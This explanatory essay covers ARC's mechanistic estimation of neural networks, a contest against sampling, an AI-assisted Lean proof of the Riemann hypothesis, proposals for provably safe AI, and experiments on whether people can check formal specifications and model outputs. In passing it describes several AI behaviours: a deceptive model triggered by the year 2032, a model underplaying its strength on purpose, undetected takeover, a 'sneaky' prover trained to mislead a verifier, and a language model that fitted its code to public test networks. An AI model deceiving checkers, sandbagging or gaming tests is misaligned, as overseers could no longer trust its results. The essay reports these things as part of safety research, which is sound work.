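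The handmade network shows only one good way to do the task. It doesn't explain why the trained network gets 4.7% of lists wrong, which someone needs to know to predict failures. The readable features may still help, but ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine them with the symmetry method, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the estimation.

ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-weight network, and would count doing the same for most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major breakthrough. In a discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just returned as its executive director, said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. A reader replied with an AI-written summary of a private tool that supposedly computes the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. According to the summary,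 the network makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to tell apart.

There is reason to doubt that simple explanation, because the summary gives the same accuracy, 0.953019, from the weights and from sampling. Even a million random runs leave a standard error of about 0.0002, so a figure deduced independently from the weights should differ from the sampled one in about the fourth decimal place. The exact match suggests that the tool sorted the mistakes in a particular set of sampled inputs into types, rather than deducing how many mistakes to expect. The summary also doesn't compare the amount of computation used by the tool and by sampling, as the challenge requires.

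### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC regards its analysis of these small networks mainly as a warm-up. It wants an algorithm that can produce estimates for any network, and it has begun with the random weights that every network has before training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the estimate as each step of training changes the weights.

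*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) addresses the base case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The paper estimates the network's average output over inputs that are independent random numbers from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

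For the first layer this is easy. A neuron with weights w₁ to wₙ adds up n independent bell-curve numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation

σ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

ReLU then sets the negative half to zero, which leaves an average activation of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For a neuron with two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, σ is 1 and the average is 0.399. Ten thousand sample runs would estimate the same average with a standard error of about 0.006.

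The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves, since ReLU has turned half the values into zeros, and they are correlated, since they all depend on the same original numbers. Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulant propagation, a method ARC introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

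The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It uses an exact formula to update them when the network multiplies by its weights. When the network applies ReLU, the algorithm replaces ReLU with the first few terms of a series of polynomials and calculates approximate cumulants from those. Finally, it returns the first-order cumulants of the output, which are the estimated averages.

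This works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums come closer to a bell curve as the network gets wider. If n is the width and K the highest order of cumulant tracked, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with K. At width 256 there are 256 averages, about 65,000 entries in the covariance table and nearly 17 million in the third-order table. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the largest table, which speeds up the algorithm by roughly a factor of n.

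A short series describes the relationship between two different neurons well because they are only weakly correlated. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and in that case the short series leaves an error that doesn't shrink however wide the network is. The algorithm therefore handles these cases separately. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, wider networks no longer gave better estimates. ARC says it found such details only because it had set itself the goal of beating sampling.

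Someone who knows the relevant mathematics can follow how the algorithm works and why it should be accurate. They don't need to read the 17 million numbers it passes from one layer to the next, and nobody could learn much from doing so.

### How much faster, and for which networks

For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth when the required accuracy is high enough. Their proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial function instead of ReLU, though they believe they could extend it. Because the speed-up is proportional to the width, the algorithm must eventually become faster than sampling as networks get wider, but the theorem gives no minimum width.

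The researchers therefore tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion sample runs per network to find the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings, though in some cases the algorithm needed less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to fall behind sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

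The results on rare events matter more for safety. *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might almost never occur in tests but become common when circumstances change. When an event's probability is below 1/N, an estimate from N sample runs is on average worse than guessing zero.

To create rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of their four-layer networks to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which would occur on average once in a hundred times that many runs, its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. It outperformed the other methods until the probability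 approached 1 in 57 million.

Wu and colleagues also tried a very simple version of ARC's plan to train models on such estimates, in which a small network learned to imitate a random one twice as wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the algorithm is guaranteed to be accurate only while the weights are random.

That limit is the most serious one, because training can make particular high-order relationships among neurons important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders will miss them. ARC hopes to identify these relationships for the estimator using an explanation built up during training. The input distribution must also have a known formula, which is true of board games but not of ordinary text. The algorithm uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling but often takes longer to run, because operations that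 make up a small share of the total take most of the time, and ARC has made no serious effort to optimise the code.

ARC can estimate the average output of a random network with about 330,000 weights better than sampling can, but it has no adequate estimate for a trained network with 432 weights, so size is clearly not the main obstacle. The structure that training adds is probably a large part of the difficulty. But the smaller network is also narrow and applies its 16 neurons ten times in a row, which would make the bell-curve approximation poor even if its weights were random.

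### A contest with sampling

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper and invited others to improve on them. ARC ran the contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate its neurons' average activations. The score depended on the error in the final layer, with a bonus for using less compute than allowed. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

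AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first full phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, explains what went wrong with the alternatives. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. The program tracking fourth-order cumulants used up 122 gigabytes of memory before it could finish. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers in these networks neither shrink nor enlarge it, so the errors accumulate over all 32 layers.

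The successful entrants improved on choosing inputs at random. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without offsets doubles the output, so a program can average over the length of the input exactly and only has to test different directions. Several teams used the same fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

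There is little room for a better set of directions. In an update to the survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports another participant's proof that no fixed set of that size or smaller, with nonnegative weights, can improve on the full version of this one by more than about 0.023%. The proof concerns an idealised, infinitely wide network, and a computer calculation with strict control of rounding errors certified the figure. Further progress would have to come from evaluating the inputs with less computation or from using information from each network's weights.

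Some entrants made progress with the weights. One team used algebra from cosmology to summarise the fourth-order cumulants in a few numbers. The resulting error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order method, which needed about 200 times as much computation. It was still about eight times the error of the evenly spread directions. The same team got better results by using an estimate from the weights at the ninth layer to correct sampling errors at the last layer, which reduced the final error by 17.6%.

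By ARC's rule of thumb, the leading methods aren't mechanistic, because they treat the inputs they try as representative of the rest. Their lead is some evidence against ARC's expectations, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do as well as sampling. Entrants had about six weeks, and Wu and colleagues had already listed very deep random networks as an open problem. The rankings were also provisional, since AIcrowd planned to run the programs again on new networks. According to jamesrahenry, a rescore removed two entries whose errors were smaller than any published technique could explain.

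For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took a weighted average of two estimates, with 75% from propagating averages and covariances through the weights and 25% from sampling. On 100 public networks, its error was about a quarter lower than its baseline's.

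### Methods that AI found

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how far AI could get on a problem with a clear numerical score. One entrant in the first phase left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to AI models. After the score suddenly improved, the entrant had a second model check the work. The check showed that the first model had fitted its program to the public test networks. Another entrant wrote in a reply to *A technique census of Phase 1* that AI tools had done most of the work, and that being able to picture what the concepts meant might have led to fresher ideas than asking a model to try 200 more.

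The main prizes depended only on the score, so a winner didn't have to understand the winning program. ARC also offered a prize for the best new method. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is less interested in opaque code optimised by a language model, but welcomes AI-written code that people can decipher. Entrants who weren't sure why their program worked had to say so.

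ARC thus cares whether people can follow the estimator, but not whether they can follow the explanations it will use. These positions are consistent because one estimator would serve many networks, and people need a reason to trust it, which they can get by understanding how it works. It would also be difficult to adapt a method for random networks to trained ones without knowing why it works.

### Two bets

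Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is essentially the no-coincidence principle, that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Suppose a simulation of billiard balls unexpectedly shows them gathering on one side of the table. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to agree with the experiment. Neural networks are an exception so far. Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can deduce the rate from its weights. Christiano believes that networks are just more complicated than the systems people have already explained, and that the first bet is very likely correct.

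The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training finds much more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. The 432-weight network is a discouraging example because it must have been far easier to train than to explain. But ARC's researchers analysed it largely by hand, whereas the bet is about automatic search.

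Even if both bets paid off, most people might not see the result as understanding. When a reader asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would be like, Christiano answered that it should predict the program's results efficiently but would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the explanation would not include a statement that it wasn't trying, but the estimated chance of winning would drop in those games. ARC acknowledges this difference from the rest of the field in *AlgZoo*, where it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

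Another reader objected that a model's weights don't determine which of its behaviours matter to people. Someone has to specify that in the question. Christiano suggests asking how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply if the model starts trying to take over. But a model might take over in a way that no investigation would uncover, and Christiano concedes that dealing with this would require further philosophical work.

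Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't. Christiano sees the work as a backup in case existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

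## A case from mathematics: a checked proof that nobody yet follows

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of code. Within a day several checking programs had accepted it, but nobody, including Alpöge, could properly explain why the theorem was true. The proof is similar to a billion-line explanation of a neural network, which nobody has yet written.

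### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all of those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth formula. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis also implies similar limits for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

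Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On 20 November he posted the code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. According to the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right way to carry them over. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

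He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports. He had also tried to produce a version in ordinary language, which he considered unreadable and put at more than 250,000 pages, though WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called that figure a joke. A few days after the announcement, he conceded that even the code was full of garbage, though it passed the checks.

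### How a small program checks a large proof

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in the language Lean, whose checking program is the kernel mentioned earlier. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft, and in 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), to maintain it (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Mathematicians have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can use.

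A set of slides by de Moura introduces the language with a schoolbook theorem, that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. Its square is then

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

which is odd because 2k² + 2k plays the part that k played before. In Lean, the finished proof is a kind of recipe. Given any n and a k that shows n is odd, it returns the number 2k² + 2k, together with a derivation of the equation above.

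Lean treats every statement as a type, which describes the objects that would prove it. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and checks that this type matches the statement. If the proof had given k² instead of 2k² + 2k, the kernel would have compared (2k + 1)² with 2k² + 1 and rejected the proof, a check that doesn't depend on what odd numbers are for.

Hardly anyone writes such objects by hand. A much larger program translates the author's shortcuts into the kernel's minimal language. Mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude because the kernel checks the translated result. A faulty argument shouldn't get through even if the translating program has bugs or the author is careless or an AI.

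### What people had to check

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, addressed much the same questions in a joint statement on 21 November. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

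People still have to read the statement themselves, which in this case was easy. Mathlib already had a formal version of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it normally has none. By a similar convention, 1 divided by 0 is 0 in Mathlib. An author who forgot these conventions could write a statement that didn't mean what they intended, and then get a valid proof of it. This was unlikely with the Riemann hypothesis, because the definition fits on one line, many people had read it, and Alpöge didn't write it.

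The axioms also need checking. Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that an author can add further axioms, or leave in the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on "sorry". Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

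The kernel itself could still contain an error. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, put all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel. He also ran nanoda, an independently written kernel, on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems need. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got the same 61.5 billion bytes of exported proof. The Lean organisations used two more checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy with no executable code, in case something in the source files could interfere. Some trust is always needed, because even a proof about a checker relies on assumptions and a checker of its own. Sutherland put the chance of anything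 being wrong at "approximately zero".

These checks cover the whole trusted base except the match to the real system, which is rarely a concern in mathematics. The definition of the zeta function fully determines it, so anything proved from the definition is true of the function.

### What mathematicians have learned since

People first learned that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. The team also released an edition for readers that is about four times as long, so, as with circuits in neural networks, the shortest version isn't the easiest to follow.

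The ideas are coming out more slowly. Alpöge described the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem, in which one has to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d roots, counting a repeated root as often as it repeats. Suppose someone can build such a polynomial in which each of N solutions is a root repeated m times. Then

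mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

If d is 10,000 and m is 100, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested chaining the lifts together, with each one imitating one repetition of a root. Studying the primes up to X would take a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

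Rubinstein has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case of such a conflict, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Holtz takes a particular weighted sum over primes and their powers and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. To make up for the numbers skipped, she multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power. She proves that if the resulting total grows no faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero in the wrong place would make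 the total swing above that limit.

The note leaves out the hardest part, the proof that the total obeys the limit. A reader has to go back to the Lean code for that.

| Version | Length | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | 17 million lines of Lean | The whole theorem |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable edition | 300,000 lines of Lean | The whole theorem |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition | 76,000 lines of Lean | The whole theorem |
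| Project called rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | Aims at the whole theorem; no full independent human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Aims at the whole theorem; no full independent human review |
| Rubinstein's working guide | 265 pages | The theorem, if thirteen unproved hypotheses hold |
| Holtz | 6 pages | The theorem, if one inequality holds |

So far, the parts people can read in an afternoon explain why a certain inequality would settle the question, but it is much less clear why the inequality holds. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević also used its own AI platform to turn the whole proof into an article, and that Slijepčević considers the article's clearer logical structure more important than the translation. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected that mathematicians working together could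 get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000.

AI models helped write most of these texts. Holtz used ChatGPT, and Rubinstein used three models. The prose is easier to follow than the code but less certain, because no kernel has checked it and confident wording can hide a gap. A careful reader would use the prose to understand the ideas and the code to check any step that looks doubtful.

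Meanwhile, mathematicians can use the theorem without following its proof. According to Understanding AI, hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an assumption. Extending the method takes more than knowing that the theorem is true. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a version for a wider family of functions. It compiles, but it uses three added axioms in place of published theorems, and people still have to confirm that each axiom matches the theorem it replaces.

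### Is the problem solved?

Mathematicians argued about computer proofs long before this one. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all maps to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them, which no person could realistically do by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson used computers to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on that proof for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it formally.

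Both times, people knew the plan of the argument and left a long list of cases to the machine. Alpöge also knew the strategy, but he had not yet mastered some of the decisive ideas.

William Thurston, the mathematician whose standard Tao adopts, discussed the four-colour theorem in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that people already believed the theorem, and that the controversy over its proof arose mostly because they wanted to understand why it was true. The new proof has so far provided little of that understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't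 fully understand.

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* concludes from the same standard that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it, refereeing it and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). In September 2026, ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treated famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding.

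But a theorem may have no proof short enough for a person to follow. Suppose we could compute, from a statement's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. Then a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so no such computable limit exists, and some short statements have only extremely long proofs. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University, who has credited his computer as a co-author for decades, has long urged mathematicians to get used to results that only machines can prove. If solving a problem required meeting Thurston's standard, problems with only such proofs would stay unsolved forever, even after a machine had checked a proof.

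The logical argument is sound, but it doesn't show which theorems are like this, and the Riemann hypothesis may well not be one of them. Its proof shrank by 99.6% in five days. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The length of the first explanation found is evidently a poor guide to the length of the best one, and this presumably applies to neural networks too.

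Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that having the proof lets people begin to understand it. This seems the most sensible position, because both sides accept that the theorem is true, and anyone looking for the reason can now study an argument that is known to work.

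### Proofs about AI systems that nobody reads

Several AI researchers had hoped for the same separation in their own field. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets their requirements. Under this plan, developers train a neural network, then use other AI systems to work out what algorithm it has learned, rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code, and search for a proof that the code meets a formal specification. A small program then checks the proof, and the hardware blocks anything that fails.

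People don't have to read the code or the proof, or trust the AI that wrote them, because the proof can be checked mechanically even if finding it takes superhuman ability. To deceive its makers, an AI would have to get a false proof past the checker, just as Claude would have had to get one past Lean's kernel.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea into a general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

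For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that the chance of a dangerous low in any year stays below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove this for every sequence of meals and activity that the model allows.

By the end of 2026, AI had done a good part of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected of it. The Riemann proof shows that AI can help find very long and difficult formal proofs, and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show that it can also help with proofs about working software. The other half of the plan, turning a trained network into code that one can reason about, has progressed much more slowly, and proofs about networks are still far from covering large language models. Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million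 programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set out to build tools for the 2024 framework and apply them in areas such as energy networks. It aimed to govern particular systems of this kind, for which engineers already have good mathematical models.

### Who writes the specification?

The main objection is that "safe" has no agreed formal definition, which would be a problem even if AI could prove anything people asked it to. Mathematicians had a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written by people other than the prover and examined by experts. A specification for a general-purpose AI would have to cover bad medical advice, manipulation, help with weapons and much else, and define all of it exactly. It would be long and new, and experiments suggest that people are not good at judging whether a formal specification matches what they intended. A very capable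 AI searching for a way to satisfy the specification might also find the loopholes before people do.

The world model raises a separate problem, since it can simply be wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is always about symbols, and that nobody can model people, bodies and societies accurately enough for such proofs to rule out the dangers that matter most. The size of the problem is easy to see in the pump example. The real risk can be as high as

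(risk according to the model) + (chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters).

The proof might limit the first term to one in a million while there is still a one per cent chance that the equations leave out something important, such as a common drug that changes how the patient responds to insulin. The total may then be slightly above one per cent, and making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely lower that total.

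Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated both objections. A specification can cover one system in one setting, so work can start without a complete definition of safety. It can also err on the side of caution by forbidding some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. The world model can include a range of possible responses to insulin instead of a single best guess, so that the guarantee holds if the truth lies anywhere in the range. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the two differ, it hands control to a simpler backup, such as a pump that delivers a fixed low dose.

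This is a good answer for the pump, because its designers can measure blood sugar every few minutes and a mismatch with the model will often appear before the patient comes to harm. It is a weaker answer when the damage is sudden or when nobody is measuring the right thing. A conservative specification might also leave an AI able to do very little, because it allows the AI to act only where its effects are provably harmless.

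The proposers' reply also needs human readers. Nobody has to follow the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect the world model and the specification, since an error in either would make the certificate misleading. For an insulin pump, a doctor and an engineer could read the equations and argue about what is missing. A world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to predict what those people believe and what they do next. Developers would probably have to train another neural network to make those predictions, and someone would then have to explain that network too.

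## Experiments on what people can follow

Researchers who use formal specifications often assume people can read and judge this part of the trusted base, because every symbol has an exact meaning and a whole specification may fit on a page. Few have tested this assumption, and the results so far count against it.

### Rules for a robot

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red ones. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what happens and when. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

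The word "every" is what makes this hard. Take a made-up set of rules for a single robot:

F[0,20] (at the flag) and F[0,30] (at home) and G[0,30] (clear of red).

F means that the condition holds at some step in the window, and G means that it holds at every step. The rules are invalid because they allow a plan that loses. If the robot starts at home, it meets the second condition at step 0 and can then walk to the flag and stand there until the game ends. A hasty reader will miss this plan and picture a robot that fetches the flag, goes home and stays out of trouble.

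Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a loss. On average they were right 45% of the time. Random guessing would have averaged about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants did tend to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A safety reviewer with the same habit would approve most of the faulty specifications.

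Participants saw the rules as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. They said they preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score a little higher, though their results varied widely. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

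Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as something people could interpret. Three of the papers cited social science to support this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to do better. They recruited 55 people for a simpler game, in which one robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red piece. The only answers this time were valid and invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A control group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that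 broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, program checked them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. With only about 15 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points, so practice may still help, but twice the effort produced no dramatic improvement. People also failed for reasons other than misreading the rules. When the rules were faulty, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules, which suggests they understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the loophole.

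One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and then asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people trained to find loopholes, such as lawyers and auditors, might do better than logicians, and that a program could help by showing reviewers unusual plans that only just satisfy the rules. Reviewers would then judge particular cases, which people seem to find easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed another team's data on a related logic and found that students and researchers who knew the logic were usually right about whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

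A program could have done the whole job in both games, because winning has an exact definition. The researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that nobody can write down exactly, such as completing a task safely. A person has to judge whether those intentions are met. However, the participants were mostly novices working alone in a single session, and experts might examine a real specification more closely. A real specification would also be far longer than the longest rules in Hurley's study, which had 97 symbols.

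### Writing for a weaker checker

People may do better if the machine is trained to make its work easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for clarity. Its answers improved, but its written solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several different ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

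The researchers then showed solutions to paid raters, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The main study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 raters. They could reliably judge the original model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The decline was steepest on problems the model itself often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier gives each solution a score v for how likely it is to be correct. In the ideal version, where scores run from 0 to 1, the game should produce two properties:

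- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, v = 0.

Lean's kernel is designed to have the second property for formal proofs. A neural network can only approximate it, so Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier in rounds to resist incorrect solutions. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, which forced the prover to find better ways to mislead it.

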